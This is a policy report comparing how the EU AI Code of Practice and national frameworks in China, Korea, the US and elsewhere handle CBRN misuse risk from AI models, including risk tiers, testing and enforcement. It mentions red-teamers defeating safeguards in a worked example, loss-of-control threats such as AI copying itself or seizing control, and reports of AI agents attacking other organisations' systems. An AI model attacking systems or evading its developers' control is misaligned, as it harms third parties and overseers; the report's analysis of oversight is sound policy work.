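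Measure 3.2 covers the tests. Its examples include question sets, red-teaming, human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model, and substitute tests for classified material. Substitutes are useful for nuclear weapons because a company can't legally use secret designs in a test. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide its capabilities. They should have relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

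The provider then models how the harm could happen (Measure 3.3) and estimates its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). The estimate doesn't have to be a number. "Probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" is one of the Code's examples. Estimates in words are sensible for an event as rare as a biological attack, but they are hard to compare between companies.

### What being a "specified" risk adds

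Measure 4.1 requires a provider to set measurable systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk defined at least partly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model hasn't reached. The provider must use tiers for CBRN and the other three specified risks, but may use different criteria for any remaining risk if tiers are unsuitable.

Because the Code specifies CBRN as a systemic risk, a provider can't decide that it isn't one and must set risk tiers for it. The Code's other duties apply equally to any risk that a provider identifies as systemic, including discrimination.

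Because a company must define a risk tier that its models haven't reached, it always has to plan for a more dangerous model than its current one. In its safety framework, it must describe the safeguards that each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

Some of the thresholds companies published after the Seoul summit would probably need more work to meet these conditions, because they use unquantified words such as "significantly". xAI's numerical limit is measurable, but it concerns refusals, and the Code allows providers to use such figures only in addition to capabilities.

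The Code is less clear about whether the tiers must cover all four CBRN domains. It lists CBRN as a single risk, so a provider might set tiers only for biology and argue that it has satisfied Measure 4.1. The provider would still have to justify how those tiers kept the whole risk acceptable, including the chemical, radiological and nuclear parts.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk, but argues that setting the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting that level when they want to release a model. This seems too strong, because Measure 1.3 lets a provider update its framework. The provider must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Having to disclose the change may deter a company from raising a threshold just before a release,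 but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

### The decision and the safeguards

A provider may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2). If it doesn't, it must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or keeping the model off the market, and then repeat the assessment. The same applies if it can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. For a model already on the market, the measures may include a recall.

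CBRN risk can therefore stop a release under the Code, unless the provider concludes that its safeguards are good enough. The companies' own frameworks contain the same exception.

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them. A provider might remove dangerous material from the training data, teach the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or offer some abilities only to vetted users. It must also protect the model from theft, since a thief could remove the refusals and filters. This security duty doesn't apply if a more capable model is already free to download.

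These safeguards can also hinder legitimate science. The chapter's recital on preserving useful biomedical abilities acknowledges that more precise methods take more technical effort. One such method is vetted access, which could give a hospital laboratory answers that an anonymous user would not receive. However, the Code doesn't require providers to measure how often their safeguards block legitimate researchers, so the recital may have little effect on a company that finds a less precise filter cheaper.

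### A worked example

Suppose a company called Alder is about to release a model. Alder has a test of biological knowledge and problem-solving, scored from 0 to 100, and has set three tiers for the model's score without safeguards. The company and all the numbers here are invented.

| Tier | Score | What the model can do | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 40 | Offers little that textbooks don't | The model refuses dangerous requests |
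| 2 | 40 to 69 | Gives useful help to trained biologists | Refusals, and filters on its answers |
| 3 | 70 or more | Gives substantial help to people with basic training | As for tier 2, and testers defeat the safeguards in fewer than 5% of attempts |

The model scores 63, which puts it in tier 2. But Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin for uncertainty. Alder adds six points in case its testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, and four in case later improvements make the model more capable. The adjusted score is 73, so Alder applies the conditions for tier 3.

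Outside testers then get past the safeguards in 8% of their attempts. That is above Alder's limit of 5%, so its own rules don't allow it to release the model. Alder improves the filters and repeats the assessment, and this time the testers succeed in 2% of attempts. It doubles that figure to allow for tricks nobody has discovered yet. The result is 4%, which is below the limit, so Alder judges the risk acceptable and releases the model.

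The outcome depends heavily on the size of the margin. If Alder had added five points instead of ten, the adjusted score would have been 68, and it could have released the model under the easier conditions for tier 2. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. Alder would also need its own evidence that a score of 70 marks the point at which a beginner gets substantial help, because the Code requires tests whose results are a good guide to what happens outside them.

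Alder's tiers satisfy the rule that at least one tier must remain unreached, because its model's measured score of 63 is below tier 3. If its next model scored 75, Alder would have to add a fourth tier.

### Outside testers and similar models

Alder needed outside testers because Appendix 3.5 requires a provider to use qualified, independent evaluators as well as its own staff, except in two cases. The provider must give these evaluators enough access, information and time.

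One exception applies if the provider can't find a suitable outside evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter for CBRN, since few people are experts in both weapons and AI testing.

The other exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios. It also must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If Alder built a smaller model that scored 58 on its biology test, and found no new way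 to misuse it, the model might qualify.

A provider makes this comparison separately for each risk. A new model could be no more dangerous than its predecessor in biology but much better at hacking. The provider would then need outside testers for cyber offence but not for CBRN. If a model qualifies for a given risk, the provider also doesn't have to give outsiders continuing access to test for that risk after release. The provider must still include CBRN in its own assessment.

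An earlier model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has received a report on it. A model that was already on the market when the drafters published the chapter in July 2025 can also serve, as long as there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model might never have had a CBRN assessment that met the Code's standards.

The rules make it hard for a company to excuse its own model by comparing it to a competitor's, because the company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its parameters if another company developed it. Companies normally have that knowledge only for their own models and perhaps for some that are free to download.

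### What the AI Office receives

Under Commitment 7, a provider must send the AI Office a report on each model by the day of its release. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin the provider used and what would invalidate the explanation. It must also compare the risks with and without safeguards and include all test results relevant to understanding the risks. For each test, it must give at least five randomly chosen examples of questions and answers, so that officials can judge for themselves what a score means.

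Measure 7.1 requires the provider to list the topics on which it intends the model to refuse instructions. The Code doesn't specify the topics, but a company that relied on refusals to keep its biological risk acceptable could hardly leave out biological weapons. Officials could then test whether the model refused in practice.

If the AI Office believes a provider is acting in good faith, the provider may send its full report up to 15 business days after releasing the model. In the meantime, it must send a shorter report that justifies the release but need not contain the test results. The AI Office might therefore not see the results of a biology test until three weeks after release. Providers may also remove information if national security law requires it, which could affect American companies that test their models for nuclear knowledge with their government's help.

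For its most capable models, a provider generally updates the report every six months. It must also report serious incidents. It has ten days to report a death after learning that a model contributed to it, and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a provider could have longer to report a poisoning that injured many people than a cyberattack that injured nobody.

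### Who signed, and what signing means

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories to the full Code as of September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it accepted the duties on CBRN but must show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

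Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as CSET reported, and is not on the Commission's list. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent, though that alone doesn't show that they refused. Providers may sign at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

A company can sign the Code without testing for CBRN risk. Many signatories are small or specialised, and the CBRN duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. Cohere, for example, signed the Code although its published safety framework leaves out CBRN. If Cohere released a model with systemic risk, it would have to add CBRN to its assessments.

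Companies that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties under Article 55 of the AI Act but must demonstrate compliance in their own way. CSET describes the advantage of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

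A company that hasn't signed the Code can more easily dispute details, such as whether Article 55 requires three capability tiers, or any tiers at all. But recital 110 makes it hard to leave CBRN out of a risk assessment, and the Commission can use the Code as a guide to how thorough that assessment should be.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

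When enforcement began, the Commission put CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself and demand corrections. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a new panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and people can report suspected breaches through a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool.

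The Commission can also remove a model from the European market. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had attacked other organisations' systems during the summer.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. Mätzler's date is probably right, since his firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models.

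One group of requests covered safety and security, tests by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but this may be the total for both groups. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China, so the Commission is also questioning companies that have not signed the Code.

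The AI Office sent guidance on outside testing along with its questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has described such testing as an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models. But in CSET's summary of Article 55, the Act requires evaluations without specifying that outsiders must conduct them, and the detailed requirement comes from the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code might therefore dispute her interpretation. If the Commission prevailed, Meta, which rejected the Code, would still need outside experts to test its most advanced models for CBRN risk.

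The Commission's later questions have been about cyberattacks rather than weapons. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, and noted that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached. On 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen complained that the Commission sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She still spoke of investigations as a possible next step, so the inquiry reported in October was probably not formal.

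Virkkunen has also said that the risks are now mainly in cybersecurity, but that advanced models might help people develop biological weapons in the future, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In the same remarks, she argued that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. The Code, however, allows a company to release such a system if it judges the safeguards adequate.

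### What companies have disclosed about CBRN

Companies have disclosed some of their CBRN thresholds, but the detailed evidence goes to the AI Office. According to DN, all the companies that received the safety questions had replied by early November, and officials were analysing the answers. Virkkunen described the questions to journalists without singling out CBRN, and did not reveal the companies' replies.

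The most direct public response to the Code is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers all four CBRN domains. Anthropic's regular risk assessments also cover chemical and biological weapons, but the company's own policy already requires those assessments.

The Code doesn't require companies to publish much. Measure 10.2 keeps the March draft's limit on publishing frameworks and applies it to model reports too. Companies publish only summaries, and they may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. CSET criticised this as a significant limit on public scrutiny. The case for keeping CBRN test questions secret doesn't apply to the size of a safety margin or the score at which a company would refuse to release a model.

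## Which other countries name the same risks?

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, but many other governments have written their own texts. China's national framework of September 2024 names nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and a second version published a year later explains how AI could help terrorists acquire them. Neither version is binding. South Korea's AI law is binding but doesn't name these weapons. Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and Australia rely mainly on voluntary guidance, in which weapons are at most one example of a broader risk. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have brought CBRN misuse back into law.

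All of these governments except China's signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which covers chemical and biological weapons. China named these weapons in its own domestic text a few months later, but most of the others did not do so at home.

### China's framework of September 2024

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. Its February 2024 security requirements for generative AI services already mentioned biological and chemical weapons as a long-term risk that providers should watch.

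On 9 September 2024, the committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which treats weapons more fully. The framework covers 26 risks. Half come from AI itself, such as unreliable answers, and half from how people use it. Weapons are in the second group, under the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies", which have both civilian and military uses.

The wording closely follows President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by the harm it could do.

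| Element | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | TC260's framework, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | "Security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | "National security, economic security, and public health security" |
| Whom AI helps | "Non-experts" | "Non-experts" |
| Activities | "Design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "Design, synthesize, acquire, and use" |
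| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Nuclear, biological, chemical; missiles |
| Cyberattacks | "Automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "Automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |

Both texts also refer to cyberattacks on "a wide range of potential targets". The English version of the Chinese framework is a translation, so some of the identical words could come from a translator who knew the American order. That would not explain why both texts list the same three kinds of harm, then weapons, then automated cyberattacks. TC260's drafters very probably worked from the American definition. They are unlikely to have taken the item from the G7 code, which uses different verbs and refers to non-state actors instead of non-experts.

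The American order also gave the example of a model that evades human control through deception. TC260 covered loss of control separately, under ethical risks, warning that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

The Chinese list replaces radiological weapons with missiles, so read literally, it excludes a bomb that scatters radioactive material. It gives no reason for the change, but China's export controls have long covered nuclear, biological, chemical and missile technology, and "dual-use items" is a standard term in those rules. The list may simply use the categories that Chinese officials already knew.

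### What the framework asks developers to do

TC260 recommended that developers exclude "sensitive data in high-risk fields" from training, giving these weapons as examples, but it did not define "sensitive". A developer could delete a published recipe for a nerve agent without much loss, but it is harder to decide what to do about a microbiology textbook. The Chinese recommendation applies to every developer, however weak its model, whereas the EU Code lists excluding such data as one option among several.

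The committee also wanted developers and providers to trace the end use of AI systems to prevent their use in making weapons of mass destruction. Under export controls, sellers of sensitive equipment similarly check what the buyer wants it for. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, but it usually can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. Many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models.

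Another measure is to restrict services to a preset scope and remove features that people might abuse. TC260's table of risks and remedies lists this measure and end-use tracing as remedies for weapons misuse. It lists excluding weapons data as a remedy for problems such as data poisoning and leaks instead, although that measure seems at least as relevant to misuse.

China's framework names weapons misuse as a risk and recommends some precautions, but it has no test for uplift and no threshold at which a developer must withhold a model. Its guidelines call for regular safety tests with varied data, but a developer could follow them without asking its model any questions about pathogens. TC260 also proposed that the authorities register systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but it gave no figure.

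It also could not have done so through this document alone. DataGuidance's *China*, an overview for lawyers, explains that the framework is neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard.

### What changed in version 2.0

TC260 and China's national computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It covers weapons in more detail than the previous version. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) quote its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here "loss of control" means that dangerous knowledge reaches the wrong people. Version 2.0 treats the possibility of an AI system escaping human control as a separate risk.

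The Chinese text also changed how it describes the people who might misuse AI, from non-experts in 2024, a category that includes people with no harmful intent, to extremists and terrorists in 2025. The new wording is closer to the "non-state actors" of the G7 code and the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

The drafters also explained that these people might obtain the knowledge from AI models, which developers train on very broad collections of text that may include the basic science behind such weapons. Some systems also search documents or the web before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

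Given that explanation, excluding sensitive weapons data from training may not be enough. Sheehan and Singer quote a recommendation to exclude it, in almost the same words as in 2024. If a system can look up a scientific paper when a user asks a question, it can still use that paper after the developer removes it from the training data. The developer would also have to control what the system can search or what it may answer.

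*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, quotes the passage at greater length. According to the passage, misuse could undermine "existing control regimes" and increase the danger to peace and security in every region. This wording fits better with arms control and diplomacy than TC260's 2024 wording, which described the harm in terms of national security, the economy and public health.

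The English wording in China Daily differs from the version Sheehan and Singer quote. One refers to terrorists acquiring "relevant know-how", the other to their acquiring "relevant knowledge". The meaning is the same, but the difference is a reason not to rely on single words when comparing Chinese and Western texts.

| Feature | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
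| Weapons | Nuclear, biological, chemical; missiles | The same |
| Whom AI might help | Non-experts | Extremists and terrorists |
| How | Lower capability requirements | Knowledge in training data; retrieval of documents |
| Harm | National, economic and public health security | Weaker control regimes; danger to peace and security |
| Removal of weapons data | Recommended | Recommended |

Version 1.0 already named both weapons and AI that seizes control. On weapons, version 2.0 mainly added an account of who might misuse a model and how. Some commentators have made the change sound larger. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 brought existential risks into policy, including the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Sheehan and Singer also count CBRN misuse among the areas where the list of risks had evolved significantly. The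 term "CBRN" is slightly inaccurate for either version, because both omit radiological weapons.

### How China grades risks

Version 2.0 introduced a five-level risk scale, from low to extremely serious. The level depends on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a project that follows Chinese standards on behalf of European organisations.

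The Chinese criteria differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's scales, in which a model's risk level depends on how much it helps someone make a weapon. They could underrate a specialised biology model that only a few laboratories use, because its limited use would tend to lower its rating even if it could help design a dangerous pathogen. President Biden's order had a separate, much lower threshold for such models. TC260 expected each sector's regulators to adapt its scale, so a health regulator could still treat that model more strictly.

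The new version also focuses more on models that anyone can download. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from these models. TC260 warned that they would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but recommended little beyond assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. For weapons misuse, the more obvious problem is that a user can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

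Version 2.0 is not binding either, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into standards and rules faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of publishing version 1.0, and rules on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. The plans for standards in early 2025 also included frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

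However, labelling may be a poor guide to how China will handle weapons risks. Control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as additional concerns. Labelling helps with that control, but a requirement to test whether models can help with nerve agents would be a new kind of rule.

### Version 3.0 and other official texts

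TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, describes how the risks and remedies were updated under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The basic approach is still to classify the risks, respond with technical measures and govern them together.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shifts emphasis towards AI agents, with a new appendix on managing them. The framework's preface warns about automated cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but does not mention weapons. The European Commission has also recently concentrated on cyberattacks.

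OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, finds that version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans and adds many that American documents lack, including threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and obstacles to carbon neutrality. Version 3.0 also lists other countries' export restrictions as a safety risk, as version 1.0 did. China's list of risks, which includes weapons misuse, is therefore much longer than the EU Code's and mixes technical dangers with political grievances.

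Other Chinese authorities have been less consistent about which weapons they name. The government warned in its November 2025 arms control white paper about the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address other forms of AI-driven CBRN misuse, according to issue 24 of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In September 2026 the newsletter reported that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI with biology.

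### What Chinese companies and researchers promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by the China AI Industry Alliance. They included DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities between the two texts, including promises to red-team models for severe threats.

The Chinese commitments cover safety teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and research, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), a summary in a database of AI policies. The summary doesn't mention weapons or thresholds. The Seoul commitments also left out weapons, but they did require thresholds. The Chinese commitments are self-regulation, so a company that broke them would face no legal penalty.

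In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that builds its own models, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning that the developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict who can use the model. A "red line" marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend development, release or both.

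In a technical report published the same month, Shanghai AI Laboratory applied this system to seven areas. One covers biological and chemical risks, and the others include cyberattacks, manipulation and AI that copies itself. The researchers found that no model had crossed a red line. They could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry, and thought a firmer conclusion would require more detailed study of how an attack might happen.

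Of the Chinese texts, this framework is the most similar to the Western companies' safety frameworks, because it allows a biological risk to stop a release. But a laboratory and an advisory organisation wrote it, and they can only recommend that Alibaba or DeepSeek suspend a model.

### The talks between China and the United States

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to begin a dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that China's foreign ministry described a "constructive exchange" between the presidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called future talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. Neither description refers to weapons misuse.

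The United States and China had last held formal talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement concerned how nuclear-armed governments use AI and did not address CBRN misuse, in which people who do not yet have a weapon ask a model to help them get one.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the latter an AI dialogue. Neither government appears to have publicly named chemical or biological weapons as a subject for the talks. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that shortly before the meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to prevent AI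 from "getting out of control" and for rules against its misuse. He gave no examples of misuse in those remarks.

Researchers outside government have been more specific. The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* lists biological threats, cyberattacks and unintended escalation among the dangers the two countries share.

In Munich in February 2026, experts from Tsinghua University discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and held a separate dialogue with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines the subject in six essays, including one on terrorists' misuse of highly capable language models and one on whether China and the United States could curb such misuse together. Unofficial talks like these can prepare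 an official agenda, but they do not commit either government.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the only national law among the main texts compared here that places binding safety duties on developers of advanced models. It does not name chemical or biological weapons.

Most of the Act deals with how people use AI. According to OhmyNews, it is built around ten high-impact areas, including health care, hiring, loans, transport and education. Nuclear power is also on the list because a faulty AI system could endanger a power station. The Act does not extend this concern to chatbots that explain how to build a nuclear weapon.

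A separate provision requires developers of the most powerful systems, those above a computing threshold, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and to be able to respond to safety incidents. The Act's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in President Biden's order and ten times the EU's figure.

This duty resembles Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but the Korean provision has no equivalent of recital 110. A Korean developer could therefore more easily argue that the law lets it decide whether weapons are among the risks it must assess. The science ministry can reduce this uncertainty through its guidance.

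South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 to study risks that include misuse and loss of control. The institute has been working with Singapore on principles for managing the risks of AI agents, according to OhmyNews. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, so its government knew about the concern with weapons, but the law its parliament passed that December does not include that concern.

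### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its voluntary *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* in September 2024. The guide has ten headings, including fairness, privacy, robustness and the control of harmful output, but none is specifically about CBRN risks. Evaluators using it should check whether a system gives out information that could help with terrorism or crime, which would include instructions for a chemical attack.

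Japan chaired the G7 when the group agreed on the Hiroshima code. The Japanese government's guidelines for business, published in April 2024, refer developers of advanced AI systems to that code, and this is the main way Japan has adopted its item on chemical and biological weapons. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes research and use, and does not penalize developers who fail to test their models.

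### Singapore, India, Canada and Australia

Singapore has published several voluntary frameworks and takes a leading part in international research on AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AISI, sets out research priorities for scientists rather than requirements for companies. Its chapter on risk assessment has a separate section on loss of control but none on weapons misuse, though studies of weapons misuse could come under the general section on evaluations. The Seoul Ministerial Statement has a paragraph on each of these risks.

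India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 sort risks into broad groups, such as malicious use, discrimination, loss of control and threats to national security. An attack with a biological weapon would fit under malicious use or national security, but the guidelines do not give such attacks their own group. They also create no new duties. *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), a review by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, describes the country's approach as innovation first, with self-regulation and voluntary disclosures.

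Canada published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, two months after the White House commitments. Signatories agree to assess foreseeable harm, including from malicious use, and to test their systems by attacking them. The code describes these risks in general terms and omits the American weapons item, which the G7 copied the following month. Cohere signed the code, and its later safety framework also leaves out CBRN. A proposed Canadian law on AI lapsed in January 2025. Canada's AI safety institute does address CBRN, and has advised keeping CBRN test data private.

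Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 has ten guardrails on matters such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The government replaced it with shorter guidance in October 2025. Both documents are mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, and none of the guardrails concerns weapons. A hospital or a shop has little reason to check whether its software can design a nerve agent, so the omission doesn't show that Australian officials dismiss the risk.

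### The texts compared

The table lists the risks closest to those in the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the EU Code, and leaves out others such as privacy and discrimination.

| Country | Text | Date | Relevant risks named | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; missiles; cyberattacks; loss of control | No |
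| China | AI Safety Commitments, by companies | December 2024 | Severe threats in general | No |
| China | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by researchers | July 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control | No |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | The same weapons as in version 1.0; loss of control | No |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force January 2026 | No weapons; risks of powerful systems in general | Yes |
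| Japan | Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety | September 2024 | Harmful output, including help with terrorism and crime | No |
| Singapore | Singapore Consensus | July 2026 | Loss of control, as a separate section | No |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines | November 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control; national security | No |
| Canada | Voluntary code for generative AI | September 2023 | Malicious use | No |
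| Australia | Voluntary AI Safety Standard | September 2024 | No weapons; risk management in general | No |
| United States (California) | SB 53 | In force January 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and other crimes by AI; loss of control | Yes |
| United States (New York) | RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | CBRN weapons; serious crimes by AI | Yes |

### The return to American law

After President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, state legislatures put CBRN misuse back into American law. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or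 by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes models that only repeat information already available from a source other than an AI model, a baseline much like the one Anthropic chose in 2023. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess these risks, but the law does not set a level of risk at which they must withhold a model. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, covered the creation or use of CBRN weapons without requiring "expert-level" help, and would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's approach, which relies on disclosure. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models. Companies can meet much of what these states ask for with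 the documents they prepare for Europe. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template by METR, combines the EU Code's four risks with passages based on SB 53.

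## How alike are the lists, and why do they resemble each other?

The main texts agree on one case, a terrorist with no scientific training who gets substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon from an AI model. They differ on governments' weapons programmes and laboratory accidents, and the EU Code comes closest to covering both. Copying explains much of the shared wording, but not why drafters in several places thought it worth keeping. Treaties, shared experts, existing tests and convenience for companies may all have contributed, though the evidence for these is less direct than the evidence for copying.

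### Four test cases

Suppose that the model's help makes a substantial difference in each of these cases:

- **Novice:** a man with no training in chemistry uses a chatbot to make a known nerve agent.
- **Experts:** a private group of microbiologists who can already grow a dangerous pathogen uses a model to make it deadlier.
- **State:** a government's secret weapons programme uses a model to save its scientists time.
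- **Accident:** a university laboratory follows a model's mistaken advice and releases a pathogen.

The table shows how five definitions apply to these cases. The answers are interpretations of the wording, because no court or regulator seems to have ruled on such a case.

| Case | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Recital 110 | EU Code | China's framework 1.0 | China's framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
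| Novice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If he is an extremist or terrorist |
| Experts | Yes | Probably | Yes | Doubtful | If they are extremists or terrorists |
| State | No | Probably | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Accident | No | If it is major | If it is serious enough | Under a different risk | Not under weapons |

Motive can matter even for the novice, who is the easiest case. A novice who wanted to poison a relative for the inheritance would fall outside the wording of China's second version, which mentions only extremists and terrorists, though the first version would cover him as a "non-expert".

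That word doesn't fit the second case, because the microbiologists are experts. But TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) gives help for non-experts only as an example of "improper use or abuse", so a regulator could stretch the general phrase to cover them. Recital 110 also combines a general term with a narrower example. The example is lowering barriers to entry, and these microbiologists have already overcome those barriers, but the general term, biological risks, is broad enough to include them. Only the Code covers the case directly, by including models that significantly increase the harm an attack could do.

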